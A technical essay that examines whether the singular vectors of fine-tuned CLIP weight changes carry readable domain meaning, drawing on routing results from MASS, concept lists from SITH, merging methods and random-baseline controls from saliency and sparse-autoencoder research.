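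Some evidence suggests that TextSpan doesn't find a coherent theme in every input. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied it to the attention heads of six CLIP models. ChatGPT labeled each head, and the researchers counted the heads with at least three captions that matched their label. The share was 56% in one ViT-L-14 but only 14.5% in one ViT-B-32. If TextSpan made any input look coherent, all six models should have scored high. The researchers didn't test random vectors, though, so it is unclear how much of the 14.5% is chance.

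Gandelsman and colleagues included random vectors among the candidates TextSpan could choose from. They replaced each head's output with its projection onto the chosen candidates and averaged out everything else. With 60 ChatGPT sentences per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Random vectors and common English words both gave lower accuracy than the sentences at every list length. The sentences therefore fit the heads' outputs on real images better than arbitrary directions do. There is no equivalent result for weight changes.

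### Pairing captions with datasets blind

Asking someone to pair the four layer 10 captions from MASS with the names of the four datasets gives another baseline, which needs no assumptions about the embedding space. If the captions contain no information about the tasks, the probability of a perfect score is 1 in 24, or about 4%. With eight tasks it is 1 in 40,320. Partial scores are also informative, because guessing gives one correct pair on average, however many tasks there are, and gives four or more correct pairs out of eight only 1.9% of the time.

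Almost any reader would pair the four published captions correctly. With eight tasks, the reader would have to guess which of the two digit captions belongs to MNIST and which of the two aerial captions belongs to EuroSAT, so four pairings would be consistent with those families. If the captions for GTSRB and SUN397 fit as well as the others, a random pairing has a 1 in 10,080 chance of being one of those four pairings.

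These odds assume that nobody chose the captions with the tasks in mind. Suppose a researcher decodes all 12 layers of ViT-B-32 and publishes the one whose captions best match the tasks. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one gives a perfect four-task score by luck would be 40%. For eight tasks, the chance would be about 0.1%, counting swaps within the interchangeable pairs as correct. Choosing the layer this way could therefore explain the four-task result, but is unlikely to explain the eight-task result.

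Choosing captions from a ranked list is a bigger problem because it makes lucky matches much more likely. If one caption in twenty suits each task, the top caption will suit all four tasks by luck once in 160,000 tries, but a researcher who may pick any of the top twenty will find a suitable caption for every task 17% of the time. Crisostomi and colleagues don't state how they chose the captions, so the correct figure could be anywhere between these two.

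Even a perfect score without any selection would show only that the captions carry information about the tasks. That information could come from the average appearance of the training images or from concepts CLIP learned before fine-tuning.

### Earlier tests with random models and directions

Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter to a classifier's decision, have had the same problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps even after all the trained weights had been replaced. An edge detector, which involves no training, produced similar images. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change,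 so those two methods passed the test.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned what generally distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Yet for MNIST, maps that multiply the gradient by the input still showed the outline of the digit. Visual inspection was also a poor guide in the first test. With integrated gradients, a related method, a bird's shape remained visible after several rounds of randomization, although the signed rank correlation with the original map had dropped to zero almost immediately.

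Adebayo and colleagues discuss a harmless explanation for part of this. MNIST's background pixels are zero, so a map multiplied by the input must be blank there, whatever the network has learned. The outline therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the map is uninformative. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the multiplication method so that the digit disappeared when the labels had been shuffled. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomized weights. More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image model, whose maps changed substantially.

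Like the digit outline, a car caption may correctly describe the training images without showing anything about what the model learned from their labels.

#### Random directions in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested directions instead of whole models. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model, and took each sentence's final vector. For a given neuron or random direction, they listed the ten sentences from one collection that scored highest along it. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set was top-scoring or drawn at random.

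| What the annotators saw | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns they found along random directions were real. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction lands in some cluster. That doesn't mean the direction represents what the sentences in the cluster have in common. When the researchers changed the collection of sentences, the pattern usually changed too, and a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. For example, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs in questions from Quora, and about dated historical events in passages from Wikipedia.

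Later papers emphasize different parts of this work. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites it as evidence that none of the patterns reflected what a neuron encodes. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) stresses that BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning.

The study's numbers support the survey, though the effect is modest. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more common along a neuron's direction. It did for 13.4% of neuron–word pairs in a collection of novels and 11.3% in one of the Wikipedia collections. If the results in the two collections were unrelated, 1.5% of pairs would increase in both, but 3.0% did.

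SITH's image check is open to the same illusion, because all its images came from CC12M. But it has a clear advantage over the BERT experiment, because SITH derives its concept list from the weights before anyone looks at the images. The images therefore test a prediction, whereas the annotators of BERT's sentences came up with each pattern after reading them. Repeating the image search in a second collection, such as satellite or medical images, would show whether the lists also fit images other than ordinary web photographs.

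### Readable features from random networks

The closest recent parallel comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries, called latents, are often easy to describe. Researchers usually have a language model describe each latent, then test whether the description predicts when the latent is active.

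In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. For each SAE, a Llama model described 100 latents and then had to use the descriptions to tell words correctly marked as activating a latent from words marked incorrectly. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped.

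The researchers also ran a noise control that replaced every word's input vector with fresh random numbers. Scores in this control stayed near chance, so the judge was not simply accepting any description. Latents from the random networks did respond consistently to particular words, such as "trainers" for one latent and "papers" for another. Their descriptions were correct, but a random network can pass on the identity of a word without having learned anything about it.

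Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many words with a common theme. Most latents in random models remained tied to one or a few words. So Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what a random network contains. They also cite earlier experiments, with one-layer language models and models trained on chess, in which SAEs did much better on trained models than on random ones. In their own smallest models, the random versions also scored lower.

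*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In the main version, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. When a single latent had to identify a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

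The restriction still leaves room for learning. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, about 29 times the typical chance cosine in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A stricter version froze the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, at random values. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so the scores do respond to learning if the randomization is severe enough. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment on SAEs themselves.

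They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that its parts are correct, and neither does a high fidelity score from SITH.

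Neither the MASS paper nor the SITH paper includes a comparable experiment on the singular vectors of a weight change. The SAE scores don't carry over to these vectors, because SAEs are trained on activations and have tens of thousands of latents. But the same design can be used, by applying the whole procedure, including the judge, to something that can't have learned the concept.

### Controls for task singular vectors

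Each of the following controls addresses only some of the alternative explanations. Neither Crisostomi and colleagues nor Gentile and colleagues report a full version of any of them for task singular vectors.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Nearest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in the same space | The decoder gives fitting labels to anything | None |
| The pretrained matrix's own singular vectors | CLIP already had the concept in these weights | SITH lists, but no domain ratings |
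| Fine-tuning on shuffled labels | The label reflects the images, not the classes | None |
| Another random seed | The label belongs to one training run | Most SITH lists pass with both full fine-tuning and LoRA |
| Rotation within the task subspace | Any other basis would read just as well | None |
| Removal of the mean activation | The label describes the average image of the domain | None |
| A different caption pool | The label depends on the texts available | Four pools in SITH, on the pretrained model only |
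| A judge who doesn't know the task | The question suggests the answer | None |

Korznikov and colleagues describe initializing their random dictionaries with directions drawn evenly from the whole space or with directions that follow the covariance of real activations. The second kind would be the harder baseline for singular vectors, because fine-tuning moves weights along directions found in token activations. A task singular vector could therefore beat an evenly drawn vector just by resembling ordinary CLIP activations.

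The number of meaningless vectors that pass as relevant also depends on how many vectors are tested. Full fine-tuning in SITH can produce up to 128 vectors in each of 64 heads, or 8,192 in total. If all of them were meaningless and 5% passed as relevant, about 410 would pass by chance, more than enough to fill a table with convincing examples.

The pretrained control is especially important because CLIP can already tell many domains apart. *Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) builds its task subspaces without fine-tuned weights. It runs a small sample of each task's images through the pretrained model, subtracts the mean of the resulting features, and keeps the main directions. If the Cars singular vectors lie mostly inside the subspace built from car images, the caption could come from features CLIP had before fine-tuning. If they lie mostly outside it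 and still decode to cars, that explanation is less likely.

SITH subtracts an average over CC12M, which represents web images in general. A car dataset has a different average, and subtracting the CC12M one leaves that difference in place. To test whether a caption merely describes the typical car photograph, one would have to average the tokens of the Cars images at the layer's input and remove the direction of that average from the singular vectors before decoding.

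It is hard to decide how long to train on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network had memorized the labels, which may take many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning and change the weights much more. Training for the usual number of steps would keep the runs comparable, but the model might then barely fit the shuffled labels. Reporting the captions at both stopping points would avoid having to choose.

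Rotating singular vectors within their subspace is a useful control for SITH but almost useless for MASS. Replacing $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt2$ changes the individual vectors but keeps the subspace, so the MASS router's results stay the same. *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* (2026) also uses the retained right singular vectors as a basis for routing, so good routing with that method isn't evidence that the individual vectors are meaningful either. TextSpan's score is also nearly unchanged if the vectors aren't weighted by their singular values, but SITH's lists can change. If the rotated vectors passed the relevance test as often as the originals, the domain's meaning would belong to the subspace, and there would be no reason to treat the SVD's vectors, rather than the rotated ones, as its parts.

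A judge who doesn't know the task could sort SITH's concept lists among the three training datasets. Guessing would be right a third of the time if each dataset supplied the same number of lists. Sorting would also prevent a list about dogs from counting as relevant to birds, as it can under SITH's broad definition of the bird domain. A stricter version would use the scoring method of Heap and colleagues and ask the judge to predict, from the concept list alone, which of several images score high along the vector. The expected score from guessing would again be known, and a judge who readily accepts metaphorical matches would not score higher for doing so.

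Only two of the eight controls, shuffled labels and another random seed, require new fine-tuning. For SITH, the pretrained comparison would be the easiest control to run, because the concept lists already exist and only the relevance question still has to be asked.

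## What the accuracy of merged models shows

Routing accuracy, unlike captions, has a known baseline. A router that guesses among eight tasks is right 12.5% of the time. A router that uses random subspaces has the same accuracy on average, because no subspace is more likely than the others to fit a given image. If subspaces made from task singular vectors do much better, they must contain information about their tasks. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the subspaces can distinguish tasks, but it doesn't show what information they contain.

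### How the MASS router picks a task

MASS runs every image through the network twice. The first pass uses a model that TSV-Merge built from all the tasks. At one chosen layer, the router finds the task subspace closest to the image's activation $z$.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and $z$ is (3, 2, 6). The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the Cars subspace, and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) span the subspace for DTD, the texture dataset. Projecting $z$ onto the Cars subspace gives (3, 0, 6) and leaves a remainder of length 2. Projecting it onto the DTD subspace gives (0, 2, 6) and leaves a remainder of length 3, so the Cars subspace fits $z$ better.

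The third direction accounts for 36 of the 49 units of squared length in $z$, but both subspaces contain it, so it doesn't affect which task the router selects. That depends on the two smaller components. A caption for the third direction could therefore describe most of the activation without explaining why the router selected Cars.

The router then uses softmax to turn the remainders into scores that add up to 1. In the example, Cars gets $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-3})$, or 0.73, and DTD gets 0.27. In Crisostomi's best-performing setting, the router keeps at most three tasks with scores of at least 0.2, so here it would keep both. MASS merges only the kept tasks into a second model, runs the image through it, and applies each kept task's classification head. The final answer is the class with the highest score from any head.

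Crisostomi shows that the task with the smallest remainder is also the most probable if all tasks are equally common and the remainders are Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Neither this probabilistic model nor the router uses the singular values, so the router's success isn't evidence that a task's first singular vector matters more than its ninety-sixth.

### Identifying the task and classifying the image

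The clearest evidence that task singular vectors distinguish between domains comes from *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence*, which measured directly how often the MASS router gives the correct task the highest score. In ViT-B-32, it did so 97.3% of the time with 8 tasks, 94.3% with 14 and 84.1% with 20, compared with 12.5%, 7.1% and 5% for guessing. The main MASS results measure routing only indirectly, through the accuracy of the final answers.

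Final accuracy can hide routing errors. With 20 tasks, the router ranked a wrong task first for 15.9% of images, but it left the correct task out of the kept set for only 8.4%. The correct head could therefore still supply the label for about half of the misranked images. Some confusions between tasks also have little effect on accuracy. STL10 and CIFAR10 share nine of their ten classes, so Crisostomi gave them a single head that covers both datasets, and an image of a ship can get the right label whichever of the two tasks the router ranks higher.

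Final accuracy can also make routing look worse than it is. Among EuroSAT images for which the router kept EuroSAT and at least one other task, it ranked EuroSAT first in 90.1% of cases, but the EuroSAT head gave the highest class score in only 60.4%. The subspaces had usually identified the domain, but the comparison between heads then lost much of that information.

### Separation at different depths

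In both ViT-B models, routing worked best at layer 9, with the MLP layers slightly ahead of the attention layers. But Crisostomi and colleagues found that at some layers the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks was as high as 40 percentage points, which is what it would be if half the tasks had an accuracy of 90% and the other half 10%. At such layers, routing works well for some tasks and fails almost completely for others.

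The router identified both STL10 and SUN397 well at layer 9. STL10 did markedly better at layers 3 to 5, where SUN397 did poorly, and SUN397 did best at layers 9 to 11. A direction could in principle separate domains without having a readable label, because routing needs neither texts nor the projection $P$. The captions from layer 3 were useless, but the published ones don't include one for STL10, so nobody has shown both good routing and a nonsense caption for the same vectors.

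Accuracy may also be high on STL10 alone because the STL10 subspace at layer 3 fits nearly all images well. The router would then send most images to STL10, including those from other tasks. A table of which tasks the router confuses at each layer would show whether this happens.

*Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* proposes MATE, a method that measures how much better an image fits the correct task than the best-fitting wrong one. This margin is the wrong task's remainder minus the correct task's, each divided by the length of $z$. In the Cars example, it is 3/7 − 2/7, or about 0.14. In ViT-B-32 with eight tasks, the average margin was negative or near zero in the early blocks and clearly positive in the MLP layers of blocks 6 to 11. So in the early blocks, an image on average fits some wrong task about as well as its own, or better.

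The low margins are better evidence than the nonsense captions that most early directions are generic. The captions could be nonsense because $P$ doesn't suit early layers, but the margins don't use $P$. The margins could still be low because one subspace fits everything, in which case subtracting each subspace's average remainder might reveal some separation.

Combining layers also improves task identification. MATE averages the routing scores from five layers, chosen with 32 training images per task. In ViT-B-32, it identified the correct task more often than the single layer did for every number of tasks tested. With 20 tasks, it was correct 86.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the single layer. Cars had large margins in the last MLP layers, while EMNIST had smaller ones there. A single "semantic layer" for all domains therefore seems unlikely, and decoding every task at layer 10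 may miss the layer where some tasks are most distinct.

### Domains that CLIP already separated

Crisostomi and colleagues also tried routing with first-pass activations from the pretrained model, which had not been fine-tuned on any of the tasks. The subspaces still came from fine-tuning. The table gives the normalized accuracies from the thesis, which uses newer checkpoints than the preprint. The last column is for a small network trained on labelled examples to predict the task.

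| Encoder | Tasks | Routing from pretrained model | Routing from merged model | Trained router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 8 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| ViT-B-32 | 14 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 95.8 |
| ViT-B-32 | 20 | 79.4 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | 8 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| ViT-B-16 | 14 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | 20 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 96.5 |
| ViT-L-14 | 8 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| ViT-L-14 | 14 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 99.5 |
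| ViT-L-14 | 20 | 91.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 |

With eight tasks, routing from the pretrained model is slightly better than routing from the merged model for all three encoders. The difference is too small to support a conclusion, because in the preprint the merged model was ahead on both ViT-B encoders with eight tasks. However, a normalized accuracy of 98% requires the router to keep the correct task nearly every time, because if the router drops that task, MASS never uses the correct head and the answer is almost certainly wrong. Pretrained CLIP evidently already places car photographs, satellite images and digits in different parts of its activation space.

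Fine-tuning still contributes something, because the router uses the task singular vectors to identify which part of the space belongs to which task. The gradient view predicts that these vectors carry that information, since training builds a task matrix's right singular vectors largely out of the layer's inputs. On this reading, the weight change records where the task's images already were in the space. The eight-task results therefore don't show that fine-tuning created a car feature.

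With 20 tasks, the merged model has a clear advantage. On ViT-B-32 it reaches 90.9 against 79.4 in the thesis and 92.5 against 76.7 in the preprint, so the result holds for both sets of checkpoints. Crisostomi attributes this to TSV-Merge placing each task's top vectors in separate perpendicular subspaces, where the router can recover them. The merged weights in the layers before the router probably also push images of similar domains apart. Either way, part of the separation in this setting comes from fine-tuning and merging rather than from pretrained CLIP.

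With 20 tasks, the trained router does even better, reaching 95.8 on ViT-B-32. Reducing the activations to one remainder per subspace therefore loses some information about the task.

The projection router also isn't entirely data-free in practice. Crisostomi chose the layer by routing accuracy and tuned the score threshold with a search. These choices can hardly explain an accuracy of 97%, since there were thousands of test images and only a few candidate layers. But the result is for a well-chosen layer and may not hold for a typical one.

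### Shared style and shared content

In these benchmarks, a domain's subject matter usually comes with a characteristic look, so a router can identify the domain from either one. Three pairs of datasets partly separate subject matter from look.

| Pair | Classes | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and SVHN | The same ten digits | Pale strokes on black; color photographs of house numbers |
| MNIST and KMNIST | Digits; Japanese characters | Pale strokes on black in both |
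| CIFAR10 and STL10 | Nine of ten classes in common | Photographs of 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels |

The router was right 97.3% of the time on the eight-task set, which includes both MNIST and SVHN. Even if all its errors had been on MNIST images, it would have recognized more than three quarters of those images. It therefore separates the two datasets well even though they have the same classes, so it must use their different appearance.

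Crisostomi expects the opposite problem with KMNIST. A Japanese character may fit the digit tasks better than its own task if the MNIST and EMNIST directions contain more of the shared white-on-black feature than the KMNIST directions do.

For example, suppose a KMNIST image is (10, 2), where the first coordinate stands for a white character on black and the second for strokes typical of Japanese writing. The MNIST subspace contains only the style direction (1, 0), so projecting the image onto it leaves a remainder of 2. Fine-tuning on KMNIST has produced the direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes style and strokes and leaves a remainder of 4.4. The router chooses MNIST because its remainder is smaller, although only the KMNIST direction contains anything about Japanese strokes.

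Crisostomi's own argument is less direct because it compares the KMNIST subspace with the MNIST and EMNIST subspaces combined, while the router compares subspaces only one at a time. To limit overlap, MASS leaves a task out of the first merge if its weight change is too similar to that of a task already included. In most of the settings that worked well, this raised accuracy only from 93.5 to 93.9, so either the overlap does little harm or the filter misses most of it. The filter could easily miss it because it compares whole weight changes, which can look unrelated even when they share input directions.

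The results with 20 tasks fit the idea that similar-looking domains are hard to separate. The router's accuracy in ViT-B-32 is ten points lower than with 14 tasks, and the larger set adds EMNIST, KMNIST and CIFAR10. But the drop could also come from keeping fewer directions per task, about 38 instead of 54, or from having more wrong answers to choose from. Counting the errors within groups of similar datasets would show how much of the drop comes from visual overlap.

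Image size is an obvious cue for telling CIFAR10 from STL10. CLIP needs inputs of a fixed size, and enlarging the CIFAR10 images makes them blurrier. Early layers could detect this blur, which might be why STL10 does well at layers 3 to 5. Shrinking STL10 images to 32 pixels before enlarging them again would test this explanation. If the router then sent them to CIFAR10, its STL10 directions would reflect sharpness rather than objects.

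### Large directions help their own task and disturb the others

Routing treats a task's directions equally, so it can't show whether larger directions matter more. The strongest evidence that they do comes from TSV-Compress, a companion to TSV-Merge that stores each task's update separately and keeps only the parts with the largest singular values. Gargiulo and colleagues cut the updates to 10% of their original size this way and retained 99% of the accuracy. Each part consists of two vectors and a number, so a tenth of the storage for a 768 × 768 matrix holds about 38 of its 768 parts.

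The pretrained model already classifies many images correctly, so the share of fine-tuning's improvement that is kept is more informative than the share of total accuracy. In the MASS preprint, ViT-B-32 averaged 56.1% on the 20 tasks before fine-tuning and 91.3% after, a gain of 35 points. Keeping only the largest 3% of the parts loses 1.5 points, or about 4% of that gain, so by this estimate those parts preserve about 96% of what fine-tuning added.

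Together, the largest parts of a task matrix are therefore enough for the task. This doesn't show that each part is necessary or that any of them represents a concept.

A part with a large singular value is more useful to its own task, but in a merged model it also disrupts the other tasks more. Suppose the strongest part of the Cars matrix has a singular value of 5, and satellite images have a component of 2 along its input direction. The merged layer then adds 10 units of a response learned from cars to its output for every satellite image. A part with a singular value of 1 would add only 2 units.

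*AdaRank* (2025) found that adding a task's top singular components to a merged model could interfere badly with the other tasks and make the model worse overall. Its merging method therefore learns which individual components to keep instead of automatically keeping the top $k$. It adjusts the selection until the model makes more confident predictions on unlabelled test images.

The MASS results are consistent with this. With eight tasks on ViT-B-32, TSV-Merge averaged 83.2% accuracy and MASS averaged 87.0%, even though the correct head was supplied for TSV-Merge and MASS had to select it. With 20 tasks, the figures were 75.6% and 81.1%. MASS uses the same truncated task updates but leaves out those of most other tasks in its second pass. A top direction can thus improve accuracy on its own task and reduce it on others, and a single accuracy for the merged model combines both effects.

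#### Directions that one task dominates

Directions are hard to compare across tasks when each task has its own SVD. Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, instead built one set of perpendicular input directions at each layer, shared by all tasks. For each direction $v_k$ and task matrix $\Delta_i$, they computed $\lVert \Delta_i v_k\rVert$, which they call the energy. It measures how strongly the task's weight change responds to that direction. They use the standard deviation of the energies across tasks to distinguish "common" directions from "unique" ones. With two tasks, energies of 5 and 5 have a standard deviation of 0, while 9 and 1 have a standard deviation of 4.

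In CLIP's image encoders, fewer than 1% of the directions were unique (at most seven in a layer with 768 input directions), but these held roughly 12–20% of the energy. Because they are strong and mostly belong to one or a few tasks, they are natural candidates for a "car direction" or a "digit direction".

Yet merged models were more accurate when the unique parts had less weight. Wang and colleagues merged the common parts as usual and added the unique parts back with a separate weight. This raised the normalized accuracy of task arithmetic on eight tasks from 71.8 to 85.0 in ViT-B-32 and from 87.6 to 93.0 in ViT-L-14. For image encoders, a weight of zero, which removes the unique parts, was a good default. A further test on ViT-B-32 varied both weights. Giving the unique parts a lower weight worked better than equal weights whenever the common parts had a weight of at least 0.3.

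They also compared their selection with others of the same size. The figures are the average accuracies after treating the selected directions as unique.

| Directions selected | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2% | 65.6% |
| Highest total energy | 73.8% | 81.1% |
| Highest spread across tasks | 76.5% | 81.7% |

Choosing directions by energy alone gives nearly the same accuracy as choosing them by spread, especially in the second model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from restraining the strongest directions, whether or not one task dominates them.

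These directions may still have domain meaning. A direction that represents cars could help a little with cars and harm seven other tasks a lot, so removing it would raise the average accuracy. In one comparison, though, the method reduced accuracy on MNIST by only 0.1 points while three weaker tasks gained 8.5 to 10.7 points. At least for MNIST, the strong directions that Wang and colleagues held back were hardly needed. They use "unique" only to mean uneven energy and don't assume that the directions represent features exclusive to one task.

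### Merging with equal singular values

Isotropic merging, the method of *No Task Left Behind*, goes further and removes the ranking of directions by strength. Its simpler version, Iso-C, adds up the task matrices, takes the SVD of the sum, and replaces all the singular values with their average. Applied to the two-by-two matrix from the introduction to the SVD, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & 2\\ 5 & 11\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}10.5 & -1.5\\ 1.5 & 10.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

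The original singular values were 14.1 and 7.1, and now both are 10.6. The new matrix stretches every input by the same factor, so it has no leading direction. Any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 can serve as its right singular vectors, so a decoder that labelled the "top" one would be labelling whichever vector the software happened to return first.

Even so, Iso-C beats task arithmetic by 6 to 15 points in all nine combinations of encoder and task set in Crisostomi's tests. On ViT-B-32 with eight tasks, it reaches 82.8%, compared with 68.8% for task arithmetic. It beats TSV-Merge, which keeps each task's singular values, in three of the nine combinations. A merged model can therefore perform well without differences in strength that mark some directions as the most important. It still needs to map each input direction to the right output, and flattening preserves this mapping.

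A second version, Iso-CTS, keeps the top directions of the summed matrix and fills the remaining places with directions from individual tasks, taken from the part of each task's matrix that the common directions don't cover. Like Iso-C, it then flattens the singular values. Iso-CTS is more accurate than Iso-C in eight of the nine combinations, with the largest gain, 5.4 points, on ViT-B-16 with 20 tasks. The directions it adds can be weak in the sum just because only one task uses them, so a small singular value in a merged matrix doesn't mean that a direction is unimportant.

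This can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that models improved when directions belonging to one task had less influence. Iso-CTS gives such directions the same strength as all the others, while Wang and colleagues weaken those that are unusually strong. Both results make sense if the problem is a direction's excessive strength, not that it belongs to a single task.

*Subspace-Boosted Model Merging* (2025) proposes a similar remedy but starts from a different observation. As more models are merged, a few directions come to dominate the merged update, which the paper calls rank collapse. Its method, Subspace Boosting, raises the smaller singular values to counteract this. The paper also compares tasks using a shared set of directions. This comparison can show that two tasks respond to the same input, but not what that input means.

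Which directions are large can also depend on the training method, not only on the content of the task. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of language models' weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. After LoRA, some of the strongest vectors had low cosine similarity to every pretrained singular vector. The researchers call these intruder dimensions and link them to the loss of earlier abilities. Full fine-tuning on the same tasks didn't produce them in the same way.

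Intruder dimensions come from the complete weight matrix, while task singular vectors come from the weight change alone. Most merging benchmarks also use full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. But the comparison suggests testing any supposed domain feature by fine-tuning on the same images with both methods and checking whether the leading directions match. If "image of a car" came from a direction that only LoRA produces, the caption would partly reflect the choice of training method.

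## Removing or scaling a direction to test its meaning

A merged ViT-B-32 contains tens of thousands of task singular vectors, so its accuracy can't show what any one of them does. To find out, one has to remove or rescale a direction and see which abilities change. If the direction means "car", removing it should harm car recognition more than texture or digit recognition. It should also harm car recognition more than removing an equally large direction with a different label would. The first comparison excludes directions that the whole network needs, and the second excludes directions whose removal harms car recognition only because they are large and came out of training on cars.

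### Edits to pretrained CLIP

Gentile and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on the pretrained ViT-L-14, guided by the concept lists that SITH assigns to each attention head's singular vectors. They started with Waterbirds, where ignoring the misleading backgrounds should help a model recognize the birds. GPT-5-mini rated all 4,096 concept lists from 1 to 5 for how strongly each related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set the singular value to zero for every vector whose list scored 3 or higher.

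| Removed from the model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| The same number of random vectors (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Vectors labelled as background | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The judge saw only concept lists, yet its choices raised worst-group accuracy by 22.7 points, while random choices lowered it slightly. This is good evidence that the labels carry some information about what the directions do.

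SITH's result is weaker evidence for the labels of individual vectors. Removing whole heads already gives 8.3 of the 9.2 points of overall improvement, so SITH may mostly be finding the heads that handle backgrounds. The random control matches only the number of vectors, not their heads or singular values. Removing random vectors from the same heads would show how much the finer labels add. Gandelsman and colleagues had reported 73% on the worst group after removing whole heads, higher than SITH's result. The 68.0% in the table is a recalculation that sets the heads' output to zero, so the details of the removal may matter as much as the finer labels.

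Waterbirds also tests only half of the prediction. If the removed vectors represent backgrounds, the edited model should get worse at recognizing places, which one could check on SUN397.

In a second experiment, Gentile and colleagues rescaled the singular values to suit a particular task. They used COMP to break each class name into simpler concepts and pooled these into a list for the task. A vector's relevance is

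$$R = \sum_k w_k \,\max_{t}\, \cos(c_k, t),$$

where $c_k$ are the concepts on the vector's own list, $w_k$ are their coefficients, and $t$ runs over the task's concepts. They multiplied each singular value by $R$ plus a constant, but never by less than 0.8. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on Flowers102, from 50.1% to 50.9% on DTD, and from 36.6% to 36.9% on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft models. Random scaling factors lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

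These gains are small, amounting to about ten of the 3,333 test images on FGVC-Aircraft. The relevance score also favors vectors with large coefficients, whatever the task. The coefficients on the list about the color red add up to almost twice those on the "ocean beach" list, so the red vector has an advantage on every dataset. Some of the improvement could therefore come from strengthening vectors that text describes well. Applying the Flowers102 factors to DTD would test this, because any gain that remained couldn't be due to the choice of texture concepts.

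The third edit was meant to suppress unsafe content, such as nudity and violence. Gentile and colleagues tested it by using unsafe queries to search a mixed collection of safe and unsafe items. The matching safe item appeared among the top ten results in 29.5% of text searches, up from 29.3%, and in 40.4% of image searches, up from 38.9%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. This edit had no random control.

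The weak result doesn't prove the labels wrong, since unsafe content could reach the output through the MLPs or the earlier layers, which the edit didn't change. The edit also oddly set the singular value to 0 for vectors strongly related to unsafe content but to −1 for moderately related ones. A moderately related vector with an original singular value of 0.2 would end up five times as strong, in the opposite direction.

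### What changes with task singular vectors

Removing a singular vector from pretrained CLIP takes away part of what the layer could originally do. A task singular vector belongs to a weight change, so removing it takes away only part of what fine-tuning added. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by

$$-\sigma_j\,(v_j\cdot x)\,u_j ,$$

and the pretrained response $W_0x$ stays as it was. A direction could therefore represent cars correctly and still cost little accuracy when removed, because the pretrained weights also recognize cars. In ViT-B-32, the pretrained model averages 48.3% on the eight tasks, compared with 92.8% for the fine-tuned models. Even removing every weight change would thus leave about half of the accuracy.

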